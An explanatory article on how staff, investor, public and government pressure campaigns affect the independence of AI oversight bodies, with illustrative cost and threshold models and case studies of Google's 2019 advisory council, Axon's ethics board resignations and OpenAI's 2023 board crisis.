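# Public pressure campaigns and the independence of AI oversight bodies

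## AI oversight bodies and what their independence consists of

An AI oversight body is a board, trust, council, evaluator or public institute whose job is to check an AI developer's decisions. Governments, founders and outside researchers have set up such bodies because developers know far more about their own systems than anyone else and have strong commercial reasons to release them quickly. Some bodies are part of a developer's legal structure, some test its models under contract, and some are part of government.

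The value of AI oversight bodies depends on their independence, meaning their ability to reach, keep and publish judgements that those with power over them dislike. Staff, investors, online followings and governments can all make it harder for a body to stand by such a judgement. Whether it does so depends partly on the people in it and partly on administrative arrangements, such as who can dismiss them and who funds the body.

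### Five kinds of body

- A company board or trust governs the developer from within: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- An advisory council gives outsiders a formal voice in a company's choices, as the Oversight Board does at Meta, where it reviews decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram.
- An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, as the nonprofit METR does.
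- A government institute does similar work for the state: Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- A law enforcer can take a developer to court, as California's attorney general can under SB 53, a state law with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published safety framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

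Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, counts Meta's Oversight Board among the existing AI ethics boards, though its daily work concerns posts rather than models. It also has more power than most advisory councils, which can only recommend, because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

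A developer's own safety teams do related work, but they report to the managers whose decisions they would have to stop. Caputo (2024) argued in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that such teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Companies have promised little such independence. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and seven received 0 per cent for internal audit.

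### Six parts of independence

Almost every oversight body calls itself independent, so the label alone is weak evidence of independence. An outsider can try to answer six narrower questions from a statute, charter or contract: who appoints the members, who can remove them, who pays, who controls the information they see, whether they may publish, and what they can legally order.

Most questions about the independence of AI oversight bodies have already come up for national audit offices, which check governments' accounts. Audit offices have had a common list of conditions for independence since 2007, now in force as the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) of INTOSAI, their international organisation. It calls for appointment and removal by a process independent of the executive, long fixed terms, unrestricted access to information, freedom over the content and timing of reports,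 and a budget that the executive does not control. It also acknowledges that no audit office meets all of its provisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a shorter test for anyone who supervises an AI developer: who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the supervisor's pension.

Appointment and removal should be assessed separately, since a president may have the right to choose an official but not to dismiss one. Even among established regulators in fields such as energy and transport, independent panels help nominate the leaders of only 46 per cent, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*. Outside AI evaluators hire their own staff, but the developer usually picks the evaluator, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls a conflict of interest.

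Funding raises the same difficulty, but more slowly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to rely on evaluators who accept no payment contingent on their findings. A fixed fee meets that condition, but the developer can still decline to pay it again the next year. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that all developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body.

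An oversight body with secure seats and its own money can still lack the information it needs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what reaches the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that assessments drawing on non-public information usually rest on one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Some of the six questions therefore have no public answer for outside evaluators.

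The power to give orders is the rarest of the six. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, but a duty to undergo an audit does not in itself give the auditor power to halt a release.

The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of body as of December 2026. Individual bodies differ.

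| Kind of body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | Who controls information | May it publish? | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or trust | Shareholders, or a trust | Usually whoever appoints | The company | Management, though directors have a legal right to ask for more | Rarely, except through the company | Much: it can dismiss the chief executive or block a plan |
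| Advisory council | The company, at least at first | The company, unless a charter forbids it | The company, directly or through a fund | The company | As far as its charter allows | Usually nothing; Meta's board can bind the company on single posts |
| Outside evaluator | Its own board; the developer picks the evaluator | Its own board; the developer can end the work | Developers, donors or both | The developer | As far as the contract allows | Nothing |
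| Government institute | Ministers or senior officials | Ministers or senior officials | The government | The developer, under voluntary agreements | Yes, while its department permits | Nothing |
| Law enforcer | Voters, in most US states | Voters, or legislators by impeachment | The state budget | The enforcer can compel documents | Yes, in court filings | Nothing alone; it must win a court order or a settlement |

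No kind of oversight body is strong in every respect. A company board has the most direct power over a developer, but its members are among the easiest to replace. An attorney general can compel a company to hand over its files, but must then persuade a judge and must also face voters every few years.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows mixed signs of independence. The government announced its new vice-chair in a notice bearing the prime minister's name (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). But the institute's directors also speak in public. On 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on the institute's own website. The institute does research and has no regulatory powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes this position as a delicate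 path while calls for regulation grow louder. The US institute also works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Each column also marks a point where pressure can be applied. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), based on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, found that undue pressure can arise at different points in an agency's life, and that formal safeguards work only if they shape the daily practice of leaders and staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish a map of who holds which power, but admit that it would also show people where to apply pressure.

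### What counts as a pressure campaign

A pressure campaign is an organised effort by several people to change a body's decision or membership by making the body or its members worse off if they refuse. This penalty distinguishes it from ordinary criticism. A critic who publishes a better analysis gives the members a reason to reconsider, but does nothing to them if they refuse. Lobbyists mostly do the same in private. Their work becomes a pressure campaign when they organise with others and threaten the body's budget or a member's seat.

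Lawful accountability is harder to distinguish from a pressure campaign, because it too can lead to people losing their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from the consequences that may follow when the explanation is poor. They want any review to judge how people decided, including whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, and to leave aside how things turned out. A similar test works here, since accountability penalizes a body for how it reached its finding, under a procedure that existed beforehand, while a campaign penalizes it for the finding itself. A legislature that questions an institute about its methods every year is holding it to account. One that first raises doubts in the week of an unwelcome report is probably doing something else, even if it does so in the same formal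 setting. A body can be independent and still be accountable, and OECD data show that more independent regulators tend to have more accountability measures.

The definition does not depend on who is right. A campaign may be the only remaining way to get an oversight body to correct a serious mistake.

Pressure comes from four groups. Each holds a lever, meaning something it can give or take away:

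- Staff hold their own labour, and can threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 after the board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.
- Investors hold votes and money.
- Public followings hold reputation and custom: they can shame a member by name or stop buying the product.
- Governments hold legal authority and public contracts, and in their own institutes they hold the jobs and the budget as well.

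Access to models and records is another means of influencing an oversight body. The developer's management controls that access, so the four groups usually have to sway management before they can use it.

### A simple cost model

Suppose members weigh the expected damage from holding a decision, *H*, against the expected damage from giving way, *G*. *H* is the chance that somebody pulls each lever times the damage it would do, summed over all the levers. *G* is the chance that harm follows from giving way times the size of that harm, plus any credibility the body loses by retreating. Members hold while *H* is smaller than *G*.

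Both quantities include harm to the members and harm to whatever they are trying to protect, so members need more than courage to stay independent. A director who isn't afraid of losing the seat may still give way, believing that a mass resignation would wreck the company or that a more compliant successor would do worse.

This example uses invented numbers, in arbitrary points. A board has delayed a new model by three months. Its members think an early release carries a 10 per cent chance of a 300-point harm and that a retreat would lose them 10 points of credibility, so *G* = 30 + 10 = 40. Before any campaign, the four levers add up to *H* = 10 + 6 + 4 + 5 = 25, and the board keeps the delay because *G* exceeds *H* by 15 points. In each row below, one campaign raises the chance of one lever and leaves the others unchanged.

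| Lever | Before the campaign | During the campaign | New *H* | Result (*G* = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff resign | 20% × 50 = 10 | 60% × 50 = 30 | 45 | Gives way |
| Investors vote members out | 10% × 60 = 6 | 40% × 60 = 24 | 43 | Gives way |
| A following attacks members online | 50% × 8 = 4 | 100% × 8 = 8 | 29 | Holds |
| Government cancels contracts | 5% × 100 = 5 | 25% × 100 = 25 | 45 | Gives way |

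The online attack alone does not make the board give way, but smaller increases in several pressures can do so together. If the chance of resignations rises only to 35 per cent, of a hostile vote to 20 per cent and of online attacks to 75 per cent, *H* reaches 40.5 and the board gives way, although it could have withstood any one of these increases. Protections also act on individual pressures. A rule against removal without cause might cut the investors' chance of success from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which takes 4.8 points off *H*. Against the full staff campaign in the first row, *H* would still be 40.2, slightly more than the board can withstand.

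Criticism affects the other side of the comparison. If a critic convinces the board that the chance of harm is 4 per cent rather than 10, *G* falls to 22 and the board should change its mind, even if nobody has threatened it. A job offer from the developer also makes giving way more attractive, but it doesn't justify doing so.

The model also doesn't require anyone to make a threat, because members act on the chances as they perceive them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which criticises the evaluators' own independence standard, describes a fictional evaluator who receives a job offer from the developer he is assessing. He worries that the developer will neither hire him nor invite him back without a glowing report, so he writes a favourable one. The developer's influence in the story comes from future access rather than a campaign, and Bak-Coleman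 argues that the standard cannot deal with this kind of influence.

The model cannot predict a vote, because real members do not do this arithmetic and resignations and biological risks have no common unit. It is useful for identifying which term a given tactic changes.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Press reports are a poor sample of how oversight bodies respond to pressure campaigns, because reporters cover a board's collapse for weeks but usually ignore a board that receives an angry letter and carries on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that bodies face 100 campaigns and withstand 80 of them, and that the press reports 15 of the 20 collapses but only 8 of the 80 successes. A reader would see 15 collapses in 23 cases and conclude that bodies fail about two times in three, when they actually fail one time in five.

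Unrecorded concessions bias the record in the opposite direction. An evaluator may soften a paragraph before anyone complains, or a council may avoid an awkward question, and neither leaves a trace. Counting a body's refusals does not solve this. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may mean either vigilant supervision or weak control earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, but hardly anyone publishes that number for AI.

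The AI cases are also few, and many of the people who describe them have a stake. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the board whose record they report. Brundage and colleagues include staff of organisations that carry out AI evaluations and would gain from a larger market for audits. Their stake does not make them wrong, and they are often the only people who know about matters such as contract terms. But it is a reason to give more weight to what they say against their own interests, such as Yoshino and Lemos's admission that their board is "far from perfect".

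Most quantitative evidence on shareholder campaigns and political pressure on regulators comes from other fields, which have longer records than AI oversight. Some of it measures only formal rules. The OECD scores for regulators' independence, for example, rose from 4.11 to 4.14 out of 6 between 2018 and 2023, but they do not measure how regulators respond to pressure from ministers. The gap between rules and behaviour can be wide. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, used many of them but never the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

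AI oversight also differs in setting from banking and ordinary listed companies. A bank supervisor has a statute and escalating sanctions, while an AI evaluator has a contract. Founders control most of the votes at some AI companies, but not at an ordinary listed company. Pressure may well work the same way across these settings, since a threat to a budget is much the same in a central bank as in a testing institute. But it may not succeed as often, so a success rate from banking or ordinary listed companies is at best a rough starting guess for AI.

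## Pressure from staff: Google's advisory council in 2019 and OpenAI's board in 2023

Employees have no vote on who oversees an AI developer, but the developer depends on them to build and sell its products. Staff at two companies have used that dependence against an oversight body. In 2019, a staff petition led Google to cancel an advisory council nine days after announcing it. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive and staff threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, even though it had full legal authority over the company.

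### Google's advisory council

Google launched its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, named eight outside members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. He planned four meetings that year on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and a published summary of the discussions. The members could only advise. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019), one of the eight, stressed that nobody had ever meant the council to control the company.

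Many Google employees objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She had opposed the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, describes earlier protests by Google's staff. Their objections had led the company to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing images that could make drone strikes more accurate, and in late 2018 some 20,000 of them had walked out over its handling of sexual harassment.

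The campaign against James took less than a week. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat over the weekend of 30 March. On Monday 1 April a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal, and Common Dreams (2019) counted more than 800 signatures that day. By Tuesday more than 1,000 employees had signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders eventually signed. Common Dreams describes the remaining members as swamped with demands that they justify staying. On Thursday 4 April Google closed the council, saying that "in the current environment" the council could not work as the company had wanted.

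The organisers had asked Google to remove only James, but it closed the whole council. That was probably the easiest way out for the company. Keeping James would have prolonged the dispute with its own staff, and dropping her alone would have started one with conservatives. Closing the council avoided both outcomes, and Google did not depend on the council for anything. The members had no say in the decision. Walker had written that they would serve through 2019, but Google was free to change that plan.

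The council never met, so the campaign cannot have been a reaction to its findings. Bryson still thought the loss was real. The members were about to spend a day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition, and she expected that everyone, including the groups the campaigners spoke for, would be less safe without that review. She had a stake in saying so, and Google could have ignored the members' advice. Several of the experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* doubted that the council would have achieved much. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted any successor to have the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year too few to change a product, and faulted Google for never explaining how it had chosen the members. Published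 criteria might not have kept James on the council, but Google could have used them to defend its choices.

### Axon's ethics board: leaving by choice

Three years later, members of another advisory body resigned to put pressure on the company they advised. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a twelve-member AI Ethics Board. The company had followed the board's advice before, for example by keeping facial recognition off its body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones anyway, to stop mass shootings, a use the board had never considered. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive not to go public without consulting the members (*Axon’s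 Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

Four days later, nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned together. *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) acknowledges that the board had always been "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected its advice before. The members would not accept Axon rushing ahead without consulting them. Their resignations led Axon to halt the project within a day, after the board's vote had failed to stop it.

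But once members have resigned, they cannot use resignation as pressure again. Within months Axon had set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice-presidents. The Markup found that the council had put no reports on its website. By April 2023 the company was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought a maker of military drones, though it said it had shipped no Taser drones. The former members could still criticise Axon, and did so in a long report, but they had given up what their statement called an "unparalleled view" of products still in planning. The company decided what came next both at Axon, where the members resigned in protest, and at Google, where the council lost its seats because staff disliked one of its members.

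### OpenAI's board before the dismissal

OpenAI's directors had the legal powers that both of those bodies lacked. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone. Hetzner (2023) explains in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that investors had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter came first, even if they lost their stake. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no shares and often pointed out that the board could fire him.

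Tasha McCauley testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She added that the structure worked only if management kept the board informed. LawFuel's *The OpenAI Defense* notes that the jury rejected the lawsuit as too late without reaching the merits. No court has therefore decided which witnesses to believe about 2023.

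Several of them said that management did not keep the board informed. Helen Toner, another director, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year. He set them out in a document that was 52 pages long, according to his earlier deposition, cited in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In it he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

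By autumn 2023 the board had shrunk to six people: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Three others had left that year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. This gave Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a majority. Once they realized this, they moved quickly because they expected Altman to fight with enormous resources if he heard of the plan, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*.

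### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and took Brockman off the board. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company in protest the same day. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. He testified that he could get no clear answers from the directors afterwards, and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

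On Saturday, investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global organised to bring Altman back and replace the board, and were already looking at possible new directors. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, explains that the investors had influence despite having no votes because OpenAI ran its products on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft may not have delivered all of the at least $13 billion it had committed. Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", though this does not establish that the two men used those words.

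By Sunday the board's own interim chief executive, Murati, had moved to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. He was the third person to run OpenAI in three days. During the crisis the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner called this an option worth considering among difficult ones. Late on Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. He later testified that he wanted to keep "the band" together and to stop the two men from founding or joining a competitor.

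On Monday the staff published their letter, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a position for every employee. About 500 people had signed when the letter appeared that morning, and more than 700 had signed by the evening. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that the total passed 750, and Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, puts the workforce at roughly 770. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Other employers made offers too, including Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI.

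Much of this happened in public, on X. Murati posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and many colleagues repeated the sentence. The investor Vinod Khosla asked whether the board meeting had been legal. Sutskever wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. These posts mattered because they came from people whose work or money the board needed, and because they let every employee see what the others were doing. A large following alone achieved much less. Musk, who had far more followers than anyone at OpenAI, shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. Altman still returned, and Platformer reported that the board never received the letter.

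The two sides reached a deal on 21 November that returned Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Two outsiders joined him, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whose name had come up in the investors' search, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman's side had at first demanded that every director resign. Holding out for a few days allowed the board to keep D'Angelo, gain a say in who replaced the others, and secure an independent inquiry. Altman and Brockman also stayed off the new board, though Altman rejoined in March 2024.

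Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gained influence even though OpenAI's structure was meant to keep investors at a distance. It received a non-voting observer seat on the board, and Nadella was involved in choosing directors. According to GeekWire's report on his testimony, he opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested a third, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

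### Why a threat to leave can spread so fast

The letter's growth from 500 names to 750 may not measure how many people supported Altman. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person in a group a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act. The two groups have almost identical wishes, so the size of a protest is a poor guide to what its members want.

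Thresholds depend on risk. For a threat to resign, a simple version runs like this. Suppose *N* people work at a company and *n* of them have already signed. Let *B* be what a further employee gains by signing, for instance a better chance of getting the chief executive back. Let *L* be what the employee loses if the threat fails and the job is gone. Assume that the chance of failure falls steadily as names are added, so that it equals 1 − *n*/*N*. The employee signs when *B* is at least (1 − *n*/*N*) × *L*, which is the same as saying

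*n*/*N* ≥ 1 − *B*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the employee's threshold, the share of the workforce that must sign before the employee will. A guaranteed job elsewhere lowers the threshold by reducing *L*. If *B* is 30 points and *L* is 100, the employee waits until 70 per cent of colleagues have signed. If the guarantee halves *L* to 50, the employee waits for only 40 per cent. If *L* is no larger than *B*, the employee signs without waiting for anyone.

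The next table applies this to a company of 770 people. All the numbers are invented. *B* is 30 for everyone except the 20 opponents, and the guarantee halves each person's loss.

| Employees | Number | Loss, no guarantee | Sign once this many have signed | Loss, with guarantee | Sign once this many have signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least to lose | 70 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Sure of another job | 150 | 40 | 193 | 20 | 0 |
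| Typical | 250 | 60 | 385 | 30 | 0 |
| Cautious | 250 | 100 | 539 | 50 | 308 |
| Most exposed, such as staff on work visas | 30 | 300 | 693 | 150 | 616 |
| Opposed to the letter | 20 | – | Never | – | Never |

Employees have the same opinions of the chief executive with or without the guarantee. Without it, 70 people sign. The next 150 are waiting for 193 names, so the letter stops at 9 per cent of the workforce. With the guarantee, 470 sign at once. The cautious employees were waiting for 308 names, so they sign too, and the total rises to 720. The most exposed employees then join, bringing it to 750.

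(The second case resembles OpenAI's Monday because the numbers were picked to resemble it. The example shows that a job guarantee could turn a small protest into a nearly unanimous one. It can't show that this is what happened.)

Hetzner writes that Nadella used the guarantee to force the board's hand. Because Microsoft had removed most of the risk staff faced in threatening to leave, their power to do so had become hard to separate from Microsoft's interest as an investor.

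Staff also had money at stake. OpenAI's employees were waiting for a share sale, led by Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Staff of a private company have few chances to sell their shares, and Altman's dismissal put this one in doubt. If the chance of the sale going through fell from 95 to 30 per cent, an employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares would have an expected loss of $650,000. Altman's return was the obvious way to recover it. The sale gave staff a reason to want the threat to succeed but not to carry it out, since a mass move to Microsoft would probably have ended the sale too. The job guarantee made the threat believable. It is not known how many people signed for the money, and few of those who did would be likely to say so.

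At least one employee, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a reason that had little to do with money or admiration for Altman. She testified that she had feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, and that Altman's return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". Her account appears in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkariforms. In the threshold model, her gain from signing grew with the number of colleagues who seemed ready to leave, and her signature gave them one more reason to expect each other to go. Some of the people most sympathetic to the board's concerns may have helped to defeat it in this way.

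OpenAI's directors faced the same problem. If they held to their decision and the staff moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still control OpenAI, but the company would have almost no employees, and the people who built its models would work for a firm over which the nonprofit had no authority.

### Three explanations for the reversal

Observers have variously attributed the board's giving way to its lack of real power, its silence and the decision itself. The trial testimony makes it possible to compare these explanations.

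If the board lacked power in practice, even insiders who knew and believed the evidence should have given way, because their knowledge could not keep the company running. Sutskever had compiled the case against Altman, but he changed sides because he thought that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as Calcalist quotes him. He had a financial reason to fear a collapse as well as a scientific one, since he owned a stake in OpenAI that was worth around $7 billion by the time he testified in 2026. He still told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". His stake makes this criticism more credible, because it could only hurt the value of his own shares.

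The board had enough power to dismiss Altman and bargain over his return, but not enough to keep the company together without him. He could not return as chief executive without the board's agreement, and the directors used this to win the inquiry and D'Angelo's seat.

The directors' silence about their reasons can account for the speed of the revolt better than for the board's surrender. Platformer wrote at the time that the silence "doomed them". If it was the main cause, the people who knew the board's reasons should have stood by it, and only those who had heard just the one-line statement should have turned against it. Murati's conduct supports Platformer's view in part. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the material that led to the dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Murati told the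 court Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If the directors could not satisfy an executive who shared many of their complaints, they had little hope of persuading several hundred employees who had never heard them. But a better statement would not have answered Campbell's fear about Microsoft, and Sutskever already knew the board's reasons.

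The remaining possibility is that the board was wrong about Altman. If so, its charges should have weakened as people examined them, and they have not clearly done so. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them, and Murati said her problems with him continued after his return. None of these witnesses is neutral, since Toner and McCauley lost their seats and Murati now runs a competing company. According to California Insider, Altman denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

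The inquiry that the directors had secured did not settle the matter. The law firm WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, that its public statement was accurate, and that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. A committee of the new board commissioned the review. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but the full report remains unpublished. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

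The findings are more critical of the old board's procedure, and Toner's testimony supports them. The directors did not give Altman or Brockman a chance to respond, review their personnel files, or consult investors or customers. WilmerHale added that the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. The board handled the dismissal badly, even if it was right about Altman. The evidence best supports the view that the board gave in because its practical position was weak, and that its silence made it give in sooner. Whether Altman deserved to be dismissed remains an open question, and hundreds of employees could sign the letter without knowing the answer.

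### What preparation could have changed

The directors planned the dismissal but very little of what came after it. They had no successor who was sure to stay in the post. Murati had her own complaints about Altman, which may have misled them into thinking she would defend his removal. Employees would have had a reason to wait if a new chief executive had agreed to the job in advance, knowing the reasons for the dismissal, and had been able to promise them on Friday afternoon that their work and their share sale would continue. Shear arrived on Sunday night and had no time to offer them anything.

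A public explanation would have acted on *B*, what staff expect to gain from the chief executive's return. In the invented example, suppose that a convincing explanation halves *B* from 30 to 15. Thresholds depend only on the ratio of *B* to *L*, so this exactly cancels the effect of the job guarantee, and the letter stops at 70 names again. Real employees would hardly respond so neatly. The directors also had reasons for caution, since details could have exposed the executives who had confided in them or drawn a lawsuit. But they did not need to publish all 52 pages. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly cited OpenAI's legal department as saying that GPT-4 Turbo could launch in India without going before the internal safety board, and staff such as Campbell would have understood at once why that mattered.

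Finding allies among staff was harder, because anyone who knew of the plan might have warned Altman. The directors' secrecy let them surprise him, but it left them with almost nobody to speak for them on Saturday morning. They might have reduced this conflict between secrecy and support by suspending Altman while an outside firm investigated. A suspension would have let him answer the charges, and it would have been much easier for employees to accept than his permanent removal over a weekend. The eventual inquiry lasted three months, and Altman's supporters would surely have used that time to campaign for him. But the board would have had a process to defend, which Murati had found missing.

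Investors would have been the hardest to prepare for. A call to Nadella on Thursday might have prevented his complaint about the lack of warning, but it would also have given the most powerful opponent of the dismissal a day to stop it. The board also could not have found OpenAI another supplier of computing power that week, however well it planned.

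## What shareholder campaigns do to company boards

Shareholders of a listed company can vote on its directors, unlike OpenAI's investors in 2023, so an investor who dislikes a board's decision can try to replace the directors who made it. Investors have done this for decades, and researchers have counted how often boards concede and tracked what happens to the directors afterwards. Few of these campaigns concern AI oversight, but an investor pressing the board of a listed AI developer would use the same methods.

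### From a stake to a seat

A campaign usually begins when an activist investor buys shares to change a company's strategy or leadership. The stake can be small, because the activist mainly needs other shareholders' votes. Some activists are insiders who already own a large stake. Chip Wilson, the founder of the clothing brand Lululemon, owned around 8 per cent of the company when he campaigned against its board (Giblin, 2026, *Wildest Campaigns of 2026*).

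The activist then writes to the board or meets it in private, and some campaigns end there. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes how Garden Investments privately put forward its own candidates for the board of Fortune Brands and demanded a new plan for choosing the chief executive. The company soon backtracked on a chief executive it had already announced and gave a Garden employee a board seat.

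If private talks fail, the activist publishes its criticism. A well-known investor may not need to do more. Norwegian Cruise Line added five directors after the hedge fund Elliott Management publicly called for new directors.

Otherwise the activist nominates its own candidates before a deadline in the company's bylaws. This starts a proxy fight, in which the activist asks other shareholders to vote for its candidates. Shareholders who don't attend the annual meeting vote using a form called a proxy card. A cheaper alternative is a withhold campaign, which asks shareholders to withhold their votes from sitting directors without offering other candidates.

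A proxy fight ends in a vote, a withdrawal or a settlement. In a settlement, the company gives the activist board seats or agrees to other changes, and the activist drops its candidates and usually promises not to campaign against the board for a set period. In early 2026, the hedge fund Starboard Value sought control of the board of Tripadvisor, the travel review company. Tripadvisor agreed to add four directors just over a month after Starboard made its campaign public.

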